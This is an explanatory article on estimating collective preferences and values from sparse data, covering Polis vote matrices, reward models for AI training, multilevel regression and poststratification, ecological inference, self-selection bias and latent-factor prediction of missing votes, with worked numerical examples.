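# Extrapolating collective preferences from sparse data and inferring stable values from them

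## What preference data contain and what is to be inferred

Preference data are records of what people say they want or what they choose: survey answers, votes, rankings, purchases, clicks. Public bodies consult these records when they write policy, and AI companies use them to train their systems. The records are always incomplete. A national survey reaches a few thousand people out of millions, and each of them answers only a few dozen of the many possible questions. Statisticians, computer scientists and political theorists have built methods for estimating the missing answers from the available ones. Some also try to infer the values behind these answers. A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, whether or not the person has ever stated it. A value is a lasting consideration that the person would give as a reason for many different preferences.

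Suppose a city of 200,000 asks 1,000 residents to vote on 500 short statements about its future, such as "The council should close the centre to cars". Reading all 500 would take too long, so each resident agrees or disagrees with 20, which gives 20,000 votes. Researchers arrange these in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. This one has 500,000 cells, and the votes fill 4% of them.

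Each statement has received 40 votes on average. If half of those are in favour, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the statement's approval rate (the share of its votes that support it) is known only roughly. Comparisons between people rest on even less data. If the city assigns the statements at random, two residents have on average 0.8 statements in common. Only one or two of the thousand residents will have voted on both statements in any given pair, so there is almost no direct evidence about whether people who want the car ban also want, for example, cheaper parking at the station.

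These proportions are realistic. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot through Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of fourteen more consultations. Three of them appear below, beside Anthropic's and the invented city's.

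| Consultation | Participants | Statements | Votes | Cells filled | Votes per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented city | 1,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Rules for a chatbot | about 1,000 | 1,127 | 38,252 | 3.4% | 34 |
| Operation Marching Orders | 6,289 | 2,160 | 536,923 | 4% | 249 |
| Future of Europe | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 0.4% | 204 |
| Taxation in Germany | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 62% | 648 |

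The European matrix is ten times sparser than the city's, yet each of its statements has five times as many votes. Missing votes weaken conclusions about individuals more than they weaken averages. The averages are still reliable only if the people who saw a statement resemble those who did not, but Polis uses an algorithm to choose which statements each person sees. An empty cell can also be ambiguous. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* displays a whole Polis conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, using the same colour for participants who passed on a comment and participants who never saw it.

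### Four ways to go beyond the data

The city council will want to know more than what 1,000 people thought of 20 statements each, partly because it also governs the other 199,000 residents. Estimating their votes requires assuming that they would answer much as similar participants did, and the way organisers recruit can make this assumption less plausible. Anthropic admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because pilot participants who had not passed this screen were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Some absent people could not answer even if asked. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone whom an AI system will affect, and note that small children and animals might need someone to represent them.

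The council may also ask about a smaller group, such as tenants in one district. If 30 of them took part, they cast 600 votes, an average of 1.2 per statement. That is too few to estimate the group's opinion of a statement without using information from other people or other statements.

Preference data can also be used to infer answers to questions that participants were never asked. Some of these questions are the empty cells, and predicting how a participant would vote on a statement they never saw is called preference inference. Others concern statements that nobody has written yet, or general rules that are supposed to follow from particular judgments. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is an example of the last kind. About 1,000 people each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each one. Researchers and an AI model then turned the rankings and written justifications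 into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that getting the ground truth would require going back to ask people about the proposed changes, and it did not ask its participants about the final proposals.

The remaining extension is to different conditions, such as how residents would vote on the car ban if they had seen the traffic figures or spent a weekend arguing about it with shopkeepers. A complete matrix would not answer this, because each cell records a vote under the conditions that actually held. OpenAI's participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and the company says its method still needs, among other things, more context and more time for deliberation.

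### The next answer and the value behind it

"What people want" can mean two different things. One is the answer a person would give if asked. Researchers can check a prediction of that answer by asking the person or, with less effort, by hiding some votes already cast and trying to predict them. Lequeu and colleagues take the second approach, fitting their models on 70% of the votes, tuning them on 15% and testing them on the remaining 15%. This tests predictions only for cells of the vote matrix that participants reached. It also assumes that an answer already exists for every cell. In their notation, each cell of the complete matrix holds either support or opposition.

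The other target is what the person values, which a single answer can't establish. A resident who votes against the car ban may value her independence, fear for her brother's shop, or distrust the mayor. All three explanations predict the vote she cast, but they predict different votes if the council adds free buses or compensation for shops, or if a new mayor proposes the same plan. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to find a pattern in what she says next month, how she votes under another wording, which reasons she gives, and whether she stands by her vote once she knows more. A model could predict all her votes on the existing 500 statements and still be wrong about why she cast them.

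Predicting people's preferences is easy to confuse with inferring their values. OpenAI had a model apply the Model Spec to rank the same responses that participants ranked, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This is good evidence about their answers to those prompts, but it doesn't establish that they share the Spec's principles, because people can pick the same response for different reasons.

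### The apple and the chocolate bar

Weijzen (2008), in *Dynamics of Food Choice and Sensory Specific Satiety*, found that about one in four participants did not act on their stated choice of a healthy snack. Live Science's *Snacks Overpower Our Best Intentions* reports that in this study, Dutch researchers asked 585 people to choose an apple, a banana, a candy bar or a molasses waffle, and about half chose fruit. A week later the researchers offered them the real snacks, and 27% of those who had chosen fruit took the candy bar or the waffle. More than 90% of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack stuck to it.

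A participant who said "apple" and took the chocolate bar has a stated preference for the apple, which she reported when asked, and a revealed preference for the bar, which an observer infers from her choice. Her reflective preference is the ranking she would hold if she had the relevant facts and time to think them over, and nobody has observed it. It could be for the apple, or just as well for the bar if she decides on reflection that one bar a week does her no harm and that she said "apple" mainly to make a good impression.

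Weijzen offers an explanation of the switch in which neither response is insincere. People discount a reward the longer they have to wait for it, according to the formula

present value = S / (1 + d × T)

where S is the size of the reward, T the delay and d the person's impatience. Let the pleasure of the bar be worth 10, available on eating, and the health benefit of the apple 30, available nine days after eating, with d equal to 1 per day. (The numbers are only for illustration.) A week ahead, the bar is worth 10/8 = 1.25 and the apple 30/17 = 1.76, so she says "apple". With both in front of her, the bar is worth 10 and the apple 3. Her tastes and her impatience have stayed the same throughout; only the date has changed.

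Someone who wants to serve her well must decide which of the two to act on. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They would give self-reports some weight without taking them at face value. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers an AI system that does what a person would want if rational and informed, which is close to reflective preference as defined here. Designers of such a system must correct the preferences they observe, and the observations don't determine how to correct them. The corrected preferences might not match the person's interests either, because a fully informed person can still want something harmful.

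The judgments that AI companies collect are neither clearly stated preferences nor clearly revealed ones. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply is reacting to a concrete thing, as a shopper does, but usually has nothing at stake. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues call such ratings contextual preferences, to distinguish them from what economists call revealed preferences. They asked 1,500 people how much they cared about qualities such as factuality or creativity, had them chat with several language models and rate the replies, and then asked how much each quality had mattered to their choice of the best reply. People's answers after a conversation correlated only weakly with their survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may account for some of this, so the gap doesn't prove that people misdescribe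 themselves. Still, a developer who trains on the survey may be aiming at something different from one who trains on the chats.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Most developers have trained on the chats or similar data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, an annotator (a person paid or recruited to judge AI responses) sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model also extrapolates from sparse data, since it scores responses that no annotator has seen.

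The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the scores, the developer looks for values that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator picks the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the annotator picks the other.

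Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and 73 of 100 prefer B to C. The model puts A about 2 points above C and predicts that 88 of 100 will prefer A to C, although nobody has compared the two. The developer can test that prediction by asking annotators to compare A and C. The scores have no meaning on their own, because adding 100 to all of them changes no probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy, to be judged by how well it predicts comparisons kept out of training and by the behaviour it leads to.

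*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's statistical assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of one another and of who makes them. Real choices often violate these assumptions. If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases the procedure finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Two developers with the same annotators can therefore get different scores because they chose different pairs to compare, and collecting more data of the same kind will not make the scores agree.

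Statistical models of preference data rest on assumptions about the annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three: a preference exists, the task captures it, and pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. A preference may be missing when an annotator has no view but answers anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. The task may fail to capture a real preference when annotators interpret the question differently. Asked which response is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and another for something to act on, yet the data treat their answers as responses to the same question. Pooling can fail even when every annotator is clear and sincere. If half always choose A and half always choose B, the fitted gap between A and B is zero, just as it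 would be if everyone had chosen at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many tasks meet all three conditions, especially when one response is plainly better. Their doubts concern contested questions of harm, politics or appropriateness, where developers most want to know what the public thinks.

Researchers disagree about four questions when they work with preference data. The first is how much behaviour can reveal, since many combinations of goals and mistakes can lead to the same choice. The second is whether answers express stable preferences, or whether people often form a preference while answering. The third is whether predictions that are right about most individual votes also give an accurate picture of the group, or whether the remaining errors are concentrated in particular statements and subgroups. The fourth is whether individual preferences, even if all were known exactly,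 determine a collective one, since reasonable rules for combining the same rankings can produce different winners.

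## Estimating the views of small groups and places from a coarse survey

Thirty tenants are too few to show what the rest of their district thinks, and national surveys often reach even fewer people in any one place. A random sample of 1,500 Americans would include fewer than 20 people from each of 25 states, according to Buttice and Highton's *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* (2013). Political scientists still use samples of this size to estimate opinion in all fifty states. They argue that views vary with traits a survey can measure, such as age, education and race, and that the census counts how many people with each combination of these traits live in each place. If so, the answers of young graduates in Ohio are evidence about the views of young graduates in Vermont.

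### What a total leaves open

Without a survey of individuals, a local total allows very few conclusions about the groups inside it. Suppose 60% of a town's residents support a housing plan. Renters make up 30% of the town and owners the other 70%. If R is the share of renters who support the plan and O the share of owners, then

0.60 = 0.30 × R + 0.70 × O

This is one equation with two unknowns. If every renter supports the plan, renters account for 30 of the 60 percentage points of support and owners for the other 30, so support among owners is 30/70, or 43%. If no renter supports it, owners account for all 60 points, so support among owners is 60/70, or 86%. Support among owners must therefore lie between 43% and 86%, while support among renters can be anything from 0 to 100%.

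The sociologists Duncan and Davis published bounds of this kind in 1953. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, give the general formulas. For a group that makes up a share X of a place where total support is T,

lowest possible support = max(0, (T − (1 − X)) / X)

highest possible support = min(1, T / X)

The bounds are tight when nearly everyone belongs to the group. In a neighbourhood with the same 60% support where 90% of residents rent, support among renters must lie between 56% and 67%. Few neighbourhoods are this uniform, so the bounds are often too wide to be useful.

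Inferring individuals' views from differences between places can be badly wrong, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Towns with more renters may give the plan more support even if renters are no more likely than others to favor it. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census. About 10% of immigrants could not read, against 3% of the native-born, which gives a correlation of 0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. Across states, the correlation between the share of immigrants and the illiteracy rate was −0.526, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born were more literate.

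County vote totals can mislead in the same way. In 1968 the segregationist George Wallace did best in the North Carolina counties with the largest Black populations, yet in a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, explain that white North Carolinians supported Wallace more strongly where more Black people lived. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with larger Black populations, so inferring Black voters' preferences from the county pattern would have given a sensible answer there but an absurd one in North Carolina.

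Ecological inference estimates a group's opinions from totals for whole places. Its simplest form fits a straight line relating overall opinion in each place to the group's share of the population, then extends the line to an imaginary place where everyone belongs to the group. The estimate is right only if the group's average views are the same wherever its members live and however many of them live nearby. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested this on North Carolina's voter file, which records each person's race and party registration and so gives the true answer. In the file, 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. A widely used model by the political scientist Gary King, applied to totals for 2,465 precincts, put the gap at 72 points. One cause is that Black voters in heavily Black precincts lean more Democratic than other Black voters,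 and those precincts have the most influence on the estimate. Adding data on income, education, age and distance from a city reduced the error by about 6 points.

Every method in that test found the right direction, which is some evidence in favour of ecological inference. But the size of a gap can matter as much as its direction. American courts consider such estimates when deciding whether voting is racially polarised enough to require new districts.

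Some researchers estimate a range instead of a single number so that they can make weaker assumptions. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) used county totals to compare Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans. They assumed only that differences between counties reinforce differences between the parties within a county, and they checked the direction of both on about a million individual health records. They estimated that between 61% and 81% of Democrats and between 33% and 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. Their range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than the range from totals alone. Jiang and colleagues instead let each group's support change linearly with the group's share of a precinct. On real datasets that met their conditions, their bounds were about 45% narrower than Duncan and Davis's and still contained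 the true value more than 97% of the time.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Unlike aggregate totals, a survey records each person's traits and opinions together. Researchers usually turn a national survey into local estimates with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) calls the dominant method.

The researcher begins by dividing the population into cells, one for each combination of traits and place. Two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education and three racial categories make 96 types of person, and fifty states make 4,800 cells. A survey of 1,500 people must leave at least 3,300 of them empty. Averaging the answers in each cell is therefore hopeless, and the researcher fits a model to all the answers at once:

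probability of support = logit⁻¹(baseline + sex + age + education + race + state)

Each word after the baseline stands for a number that raises or lowers support for people in that category, and the function logit⁻¹ converts the sum into a probability. The model is multilevel because it also describes how the category effects vary. For example, it predicts a state's effect from its region and facts such as its last presidential vote, then adjusts the prediction using the survey answers from that state.

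The amount of adjustment depends on how many answers there are, which is known as partial pooling. Imagine a district where 8 of 10 respondents support a plan, although the model predicts 50% from the district's other characteristics. Taking the 80% at face value would put too much trust in ten people, and ignoring it would waste their answers. In a simplified version of the calculation, the weight on the district's own answers is

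n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where n is the number of respondents, σ² the variance of individual answers and τ² the variance of true opinion between similar districts. For a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, σ² is 0.25. If similar districts typically differ by 10 points, τ² is 0.01, and the weight is n/(n + 25). Ten respondents get a weight of 29%, which moves the estimate from 50% to 59%. Five hundred respondents with the same 80% support would get a weight of 95% and move it to 79%.

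Poststratification then converts the cell estimates into a local one. The researcher multiplies the estimate for each cell by that cell's share of the local population and adds up the results. Suppose the model estimates support for the plan at 70% among the young and 40% among the old. Estimated support is then 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49% in a district that is 30% young, and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58% in a district that is 60% young. The researcher can conclude that the plan has a majority only in the second district, even with hardly any respondents from either.

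*Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) gives two sufficient conditions for justifying small-area estimates. Among people with the same measured traits, opinion must not depend on where they live or on whether they ended up in the survey. Young people in one district, for example, must resemble young people in another. District effects can relax the first condition, but when a district has few respondents, partial pooling keeps its estimated effect close to what the model would have predicted without their answers.

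The census may also not report how many people have each combination of traits, which the method requires. Suppose a district is 40% young and 50% renters, but privacy rules keep the statistical office from publishing how many residents are both. The model estimates support at 90% among young renters, 60% among young owners, 50% among older renters and 40% among older owners. If none of the young rent, overall support is 53%. If all of them do, it is 61%. Researchers commonly assume that age and renting are independent, which gives 57%. Marbach proposes reporting the whole range instead, using the same reasoning as the bounds on renters and owners. For a set of Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas with more support from areas with less. They were also often more accurate than MRP estimates restricted to the traits that the census tabulates together.

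### How accurate the estimates are

Early tests of MRP were encouraging but covered few questions. One examined opinion on same-sex marriage and presidential voting, and another covered six issues. Buttice and Highton took 89 policy questions from large American surveys, each with at least 25,000 respondents, and treated the respondents as the whole population. For each question, they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, used MRP to estimate state opinion from each sample, and compared the estimates with the states' averages in the full data.

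Averaged over the 200 samples, the correlation between MRP's estimates and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 for the worst question to 0.91 for the best, with a median of 0.56. It was below 0.5 for 33 of the 89 questions. The average correlation was 0.81 for questions on abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, and 0.51 for the others. On nearly half the questions, the typical error for a state was at least three-quarters of the standard deviation of true opinion across states. If that standard deviation were 6 points, the typical error would be at least 4.5 points.

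Most of the variation came from how much the states really differed and how well facts about the states predicted those differences. The strength of the individual traits in the model made little difference. This qualifies the statisticians' case, because knowing that views vary with age and education is not enough if the places have similar mixes of people, or if they differ for reasons that no available variable measures. Pollsters do use facts about places. *Predicting 2016 State Presidential Election Results* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, 2017), for instance, included each state's past turnout and party vote shares in its model. A city that wants to estimate opinion district by district would need something like past referendum results for each district.

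A low correlation doesn't always mean a large error. If true support ranges only from 49% to 51% across states, a method can rank them almost at random and still be within a point or two for each. Such estimates may be good enough for a council that needs to know roughly how many people support a plan, but they are useless to a researcher who wants to know whether politicians in more supportive states vote differently. Buttice and Highton raise a more awkward problem, which is that without the true values, a researcher with a single national sample can hardly tell whether the estimates are good. Their reply is part of a blog exchange hosted by the statistician Andrew Gelman, one of the method's originators (Gelman 2013).

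### When people choose whether to answer

The tests above drew their samples at random. Outside such experiments, people decide for themselves whether to answer, and their decision may be related to their opinion. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the resulting error:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here the error is the sample average minus the population average, N is the population size, n is the number of people who respond, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. The term ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and holding the opinion.

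The derivation of Meng's identity starts by giving each person in the population a 1 for responding and a 0 for not responding. The sample average then equals the population average of the product of response and opinion, divided by the response rate n/N. Subtracting the population's average opinion leaves the covariance of response and opinion, divided by the response rate. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives the identity. It holds however people came to respond, as long as their answers are accurate.

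Take a million volunteers from a country of 200 million that is evenly divided on a question, so that σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is

0.005 × √(199,000,000/1,000,000) × 0.5 = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error for a million random respondents would be 0.1 points. A random sample with a typical error of 3.5 points needs only about 200 people, so the million volunteers are worth about 200 random respondents. A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, and the behaviour behind it is unremarkable too. It arises if 5.35 in every thousand supporters volunteer, against 4.65 in every thousand opponents.

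Random selection works because it keeps ρ close to 1/√N, which is 0.00007 in a country of this size. Self-selection does not keep ρ this small, and a larger sample mainly makes people more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it includes only people who responded.

Elections eventually reveal the true average, and Meng used the 2016 American result to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in a large academic survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be worth about 400 random ones. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people, whom the organisers had chosen to match American adults on traits such as gender and race. Before any weighting, the state samples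 had these values for estimating Trump's share of the vote:

| State | Respondents | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4,222 | 19 |
| California | 4,035 | 13 |
| Alaska | 117 | 18 |
| Vermont | 85 | 12 |

Part of this error comes from respondents who did not vote, but counting only people whose vote the organisers could confirm reduced the typical error in Trump's share only from 13 points to 12. Matching people on demographic traits had not removed the difference between Trump supporters who answer surveys and those who don't.

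### Opt-in panels on AI

Most people who give AI companies their views are volunteers, including the participants in OpenAI's public-input exercise. Academic studies often recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, reports that such studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states. Dai adds that researchers at a workshop on public feedback were unsure how this affects who takes part. Dai also describes polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A panel that attracts people who already like AI could therefore misrepresent what the public wants from it.

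Suppose half of 260 million adults are enthusiastic about AI and half are sceptical, and enthusiasts are twice as likely to join a panel of 1,000. Two-thirds of the panel will be enthusiasts, so the result will be off by 17 points on any question on which all enthusiasts answer one way and all sceptics the other. On such a question, the panel is about as accurate as a random sample of nine people. The correlation between joining the panel and being enthusiastic is only 0.00065, far lower than the correlation for the million volunteers, but the error is almost five times larger because the panel is such a small fraction of the population.

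The error differs from question to question. Enthusiasm for AI might strongly affect whether someone wants a chatbot to give medical advice and have no effect on whether they want it to cite its sources. Meng points out that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. Anthropic's screening of participants may have made its panel less like the public on questions where familiarity with AI changes people's opinions.

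Survey statisticians most often handle this problem by weighting the volunteers. Suppose 80% of a panel is young, against 40% of the population, with support again at 70% among the young and 40% among the old. The panel's raw average is 64%, and poststratification corrects it to 52%. The correction works if young volunteers think like other young people, so the choice of traits to weight by is critical. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* reports that in an earlier study, the choice of variables affected the accuracy of such corrections much more than the statistical method did, and that adding political variables improved on demographics alone. By the same logic, an AI panel should ask its members how much they use and trust AI, and weight them to match figures from a random survey. Adding more volunteers will not help much, and neither will adding simulated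 respondents (language models that answer in people's place) if they are modeled on the same volunteers.

Readers of panel results should also check what an "effective sample size" accounts for. The usual version reflects the precision lost through unequal weights, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it omits any selection bias that remains after weighting.

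Others question how much Meng's correlation reveals about selection. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applied his framework to two huge surveys, one run through Facebook and one by the Census Bureau. In reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021) argues that a correlation calculated from the total error also includes mistakes unrelated to who responded. If a badly worded question led everyone to answer yes, even a perfect random sample would appear to have a large selection problem. It also defends the Facebook survey as suitable for several other purposes. These are fair objections to using the correlation to diagnose selection problems, but an organiser who wants the true average still has to deal with error from every source.

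Errors in a past survey can sometimes be used to correct a new one. Chooi used the 2016 correlations to correct the 2024 survey before weighting, which cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years, and Chooi warns that this may change. It also required an election result to measure the earlier bias, and no election shows how many people support a rule for chatbots. The closest substitute is to ask a small random sample some of the panel's questions, follow up with people who do not reply at first, and compare their answers with the panel's.

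## Predicting the votes that participants did not cast

Even a random sample of residents would leave most of the city's vote matrix empty, because hardly anyone will read 500 statements. The people who build online consultations argue that the existing votes contain much of the missing information, because opinions are correlated. For example, someone who wants cars out of the centre is more likely than others to want wider cycle lanes and less likely to want cheaper parking. A few votes can therefore show roughly which participants a person tends to agree with, and those participants' votes suggest how that person would vote on the remaining statements.

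At large scales, participants cannot vote on every statement. In a thought experiment in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), every human being contributes one statement and can judge a statement in ten seconds. If they all did nothing else for a year, they would fill 0.04% of the vote matrix.

Predictions could also correct for differences in how much people vote. Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis consultations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. Half of the participants cast 28 votes or fewer in their first session, but the most active tenth cast at least 136. If the most active voters in the city are mostly drivers, drivers will dominate the totals. Predicting the missing votes would give every resident the same number of votes. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that some platforms use predictions for this purpose, but warns that simulating people's votes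 carries significant risks.

### How Polis fills the gaps

Polis shows participants one statement at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. Gelauff found that when organisers let through most of the statements participants submit, the typical participant votes on only 15% of those available.

One of the first large tests of Polis took place in Taiwan in 2015, when nearly 2,000 people discussed whether Uber should be allowed to operate. According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and replaces each missing vote with the statement's average. If 70% of voters agree with a statement and 30% disagree, everyone who never saw it gets +0.4, whether they drive a taxi or work for Uber. The software then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which participants differ most,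 places everyone on a two-dimensional map, and sorts people who are close together into between two and five opinion groups. It uses the filled-in values only to draw the map and form the groups, and counts only real votes when it reports how a group voted.

In the Uber discussion, the map separated the company's supporters from its opponents without any information about who drove a taxi. This is good evidence that votes can locate people. But the direction that separated the two camps accounted for only 22% of the variation in votes, and the second direction, related to regulation, accounted for another 6%, so the map leaves out the remaining 72%.

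Filling gaps with averages pulls people who vote little toward the centre of the map. Before drawing the map, Polis subtracts each statement's average from its column, which turns every filled-in cell into a zero. Suppose a resident would be 10 units from the centre if she voted on all 500 statements. If she votes on 20 random ones, the other 480 contribute nothing, and her distance from the centre is on average 10 × 20/500 = 0.4 units. To compensate, Polis multiplies her position by √(500/20) = 5, which moves her to 2. A neighbour with the same opinions who casts 80 votes moves from 1.6 to 4.

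Without the square root, both would end up at 10 on average, but Small and colleagues found that this correction gave too much weight to people's first few votes. The square-root version can still overcorrect, because Polis tends to show divisive statements early, and votes on those are more informative than votes on random ones. The developers call their treatment of missing data "somewhat ad hoc".

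Except in very short conversations, people with fewer than seven votes don't appear on the map. The software can hardly estimate their positions, but the rule excludes many participants. In Gelauff's data, a quarter cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only 8.5% of all participants returned for a second.

The groups also depend on how the software works. Polis updates its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous version. Gelauff recalculated the number of opinion groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, and the result differed from Polis's in 42 of them. Neither number is necessarily right, so a newspaper report that "the public fell into two camps" may partly reflect how the software calculates groups.

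### Learning from similar voters

Netflix and other companies use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's response from the responses of people with similar records. To predict a resident's vote on the car ban, a researcher could find the ten people whose other votes most resemble hers. If eight of them support the ban, the predicted chance that she supports it is 80%. This number differs from person to person, unlike the average that Polis fills in.

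The method can also compare statements instead of people. Gelauff used it to examine Polis's practice of automatically recording that people agree with the statements they submit. He used authors' earlier votes to predict their views of their own statements, using only pairs of statements with at least ten voters in common. About half of 14,105 submitted statements had enough data. For 18.5% of these, the method predicted that the author would disagree with their own statement. Some authors may have submitted a view they did not hold, and the method may have been wrong about others, but nobody asked the authors what they thought.

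In the invented city, such comparisons would be hopeless, since any two statements have only one or two voters in common. A latent-factor model gets around this by giving every person and every statement a position on a few hidden dimensions. To predict a vote, it multiplies the two positions, one dimension at a time, and adds up the results. For a resident at (1, −0.5) and a statement at (0.8, 0.4), this gives

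1 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6

and the probability that she agrees is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) = 65%

A computer searches for the positions that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Nobody chooses the meaning of the dimensions in advance, though a researcher may notice afterwards that one looks like attitudes to cars. Most versions also give each statement a number for its general popularity. With two dimensions, the city's model estimates 3,500 numbers from 20,000 votes and uses them to predict the votes in all 480,000 empty cells. It can compare two residents who never voted on the same statement, because other people's votes link the statements they did vote on.

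A simplified city with one dimension shows why a few votes reveal a lot about a resident. Half the residents are at +1, the pro-car end, and half are at −1, while every statement is at either 0.8 or −0.8. A resident at +1 then takes the pro-car side 69% of the time, and a resident at −1 does so 31% of the time. Each pro-car vote multiplies the odds that a resident belongs to the pro-car half by 2.2, and each vote the other way divides them by 2.2. After three pro-car votes and one against, the odds are 5 to 1. After 14 pro-car votes and 6 against, they are about 600 to 1. More votes would make the resident's position more certain, but even with the exact position, the model would predict the next vote correctly only 69% of the time.

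Latent-factor models, also known as matrix factorization, are in everyday use. Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square*, give the example of Birdwatch, the system through which Twitter users wrote and rated fact-checking notes. Its model separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to raters with a particular outlook. The system selects notes that score high on general helpfulness, which requires support from raters with different viewpoints (*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, 2025).

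Researchers also use these models to fill in the missing votes in real datasets before testing other algorithms on them, as in the experiments with Polis data in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022). But the completed matrices are a poor test of prediction methods, because the filled cells fit a few hidden dimensions by construction. Any method that assumes such dimensions would look more accurate than it is.

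### Placing statements nobody has voted on

A latent-factor model can't place a statement without votes on it, and participants keep writing new statements. This matters especially for Remesh, a commercial platform where people answer open questions in their own words and then vote on one another's answers. According to Lequeu and colleagues, Remesh predicts the missing votes by combining hidden dimensions with a language model's representation of the text.

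*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders met in a video call, answered questions on Remesh and rated the answers. An algorithm picked out answers that might be common ground, a language model turned these into polished statements, and the participants voted on the results. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, report three trials of a similar process with the American public, which produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the guidelines. A final vote is a useful safeguard because people judge the actual text, but it doesn't help when the predictions wrongly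 rank a good answer too low to reach the vote.

In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) describe the underlying problem, which they call elicitation inference optimization, as approximating the views of N people on K statements from as few votes, n, as possible. Their model, STUMP, uses a language model to turn the text of each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, which helps place the statement on the hidden dimensions. STUMP can therefore predict how people will vote on a statement before anyone has voted on it. What it learns in one language or consultation can also help it make predictions in another.

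Konya and colleagues measure data efficiency as NK/n, the number of cells in the matrix divided by the number of votes collected. For the invented city it is

1,000 × 500 / 20,000 = 25

so each vote has to stand for 25 cells. For the Future of Europe consultation, the figure is 266. The ratio by itself shows only how much a model must infer. It is high for any sparse matrix, however bad the predictions are.

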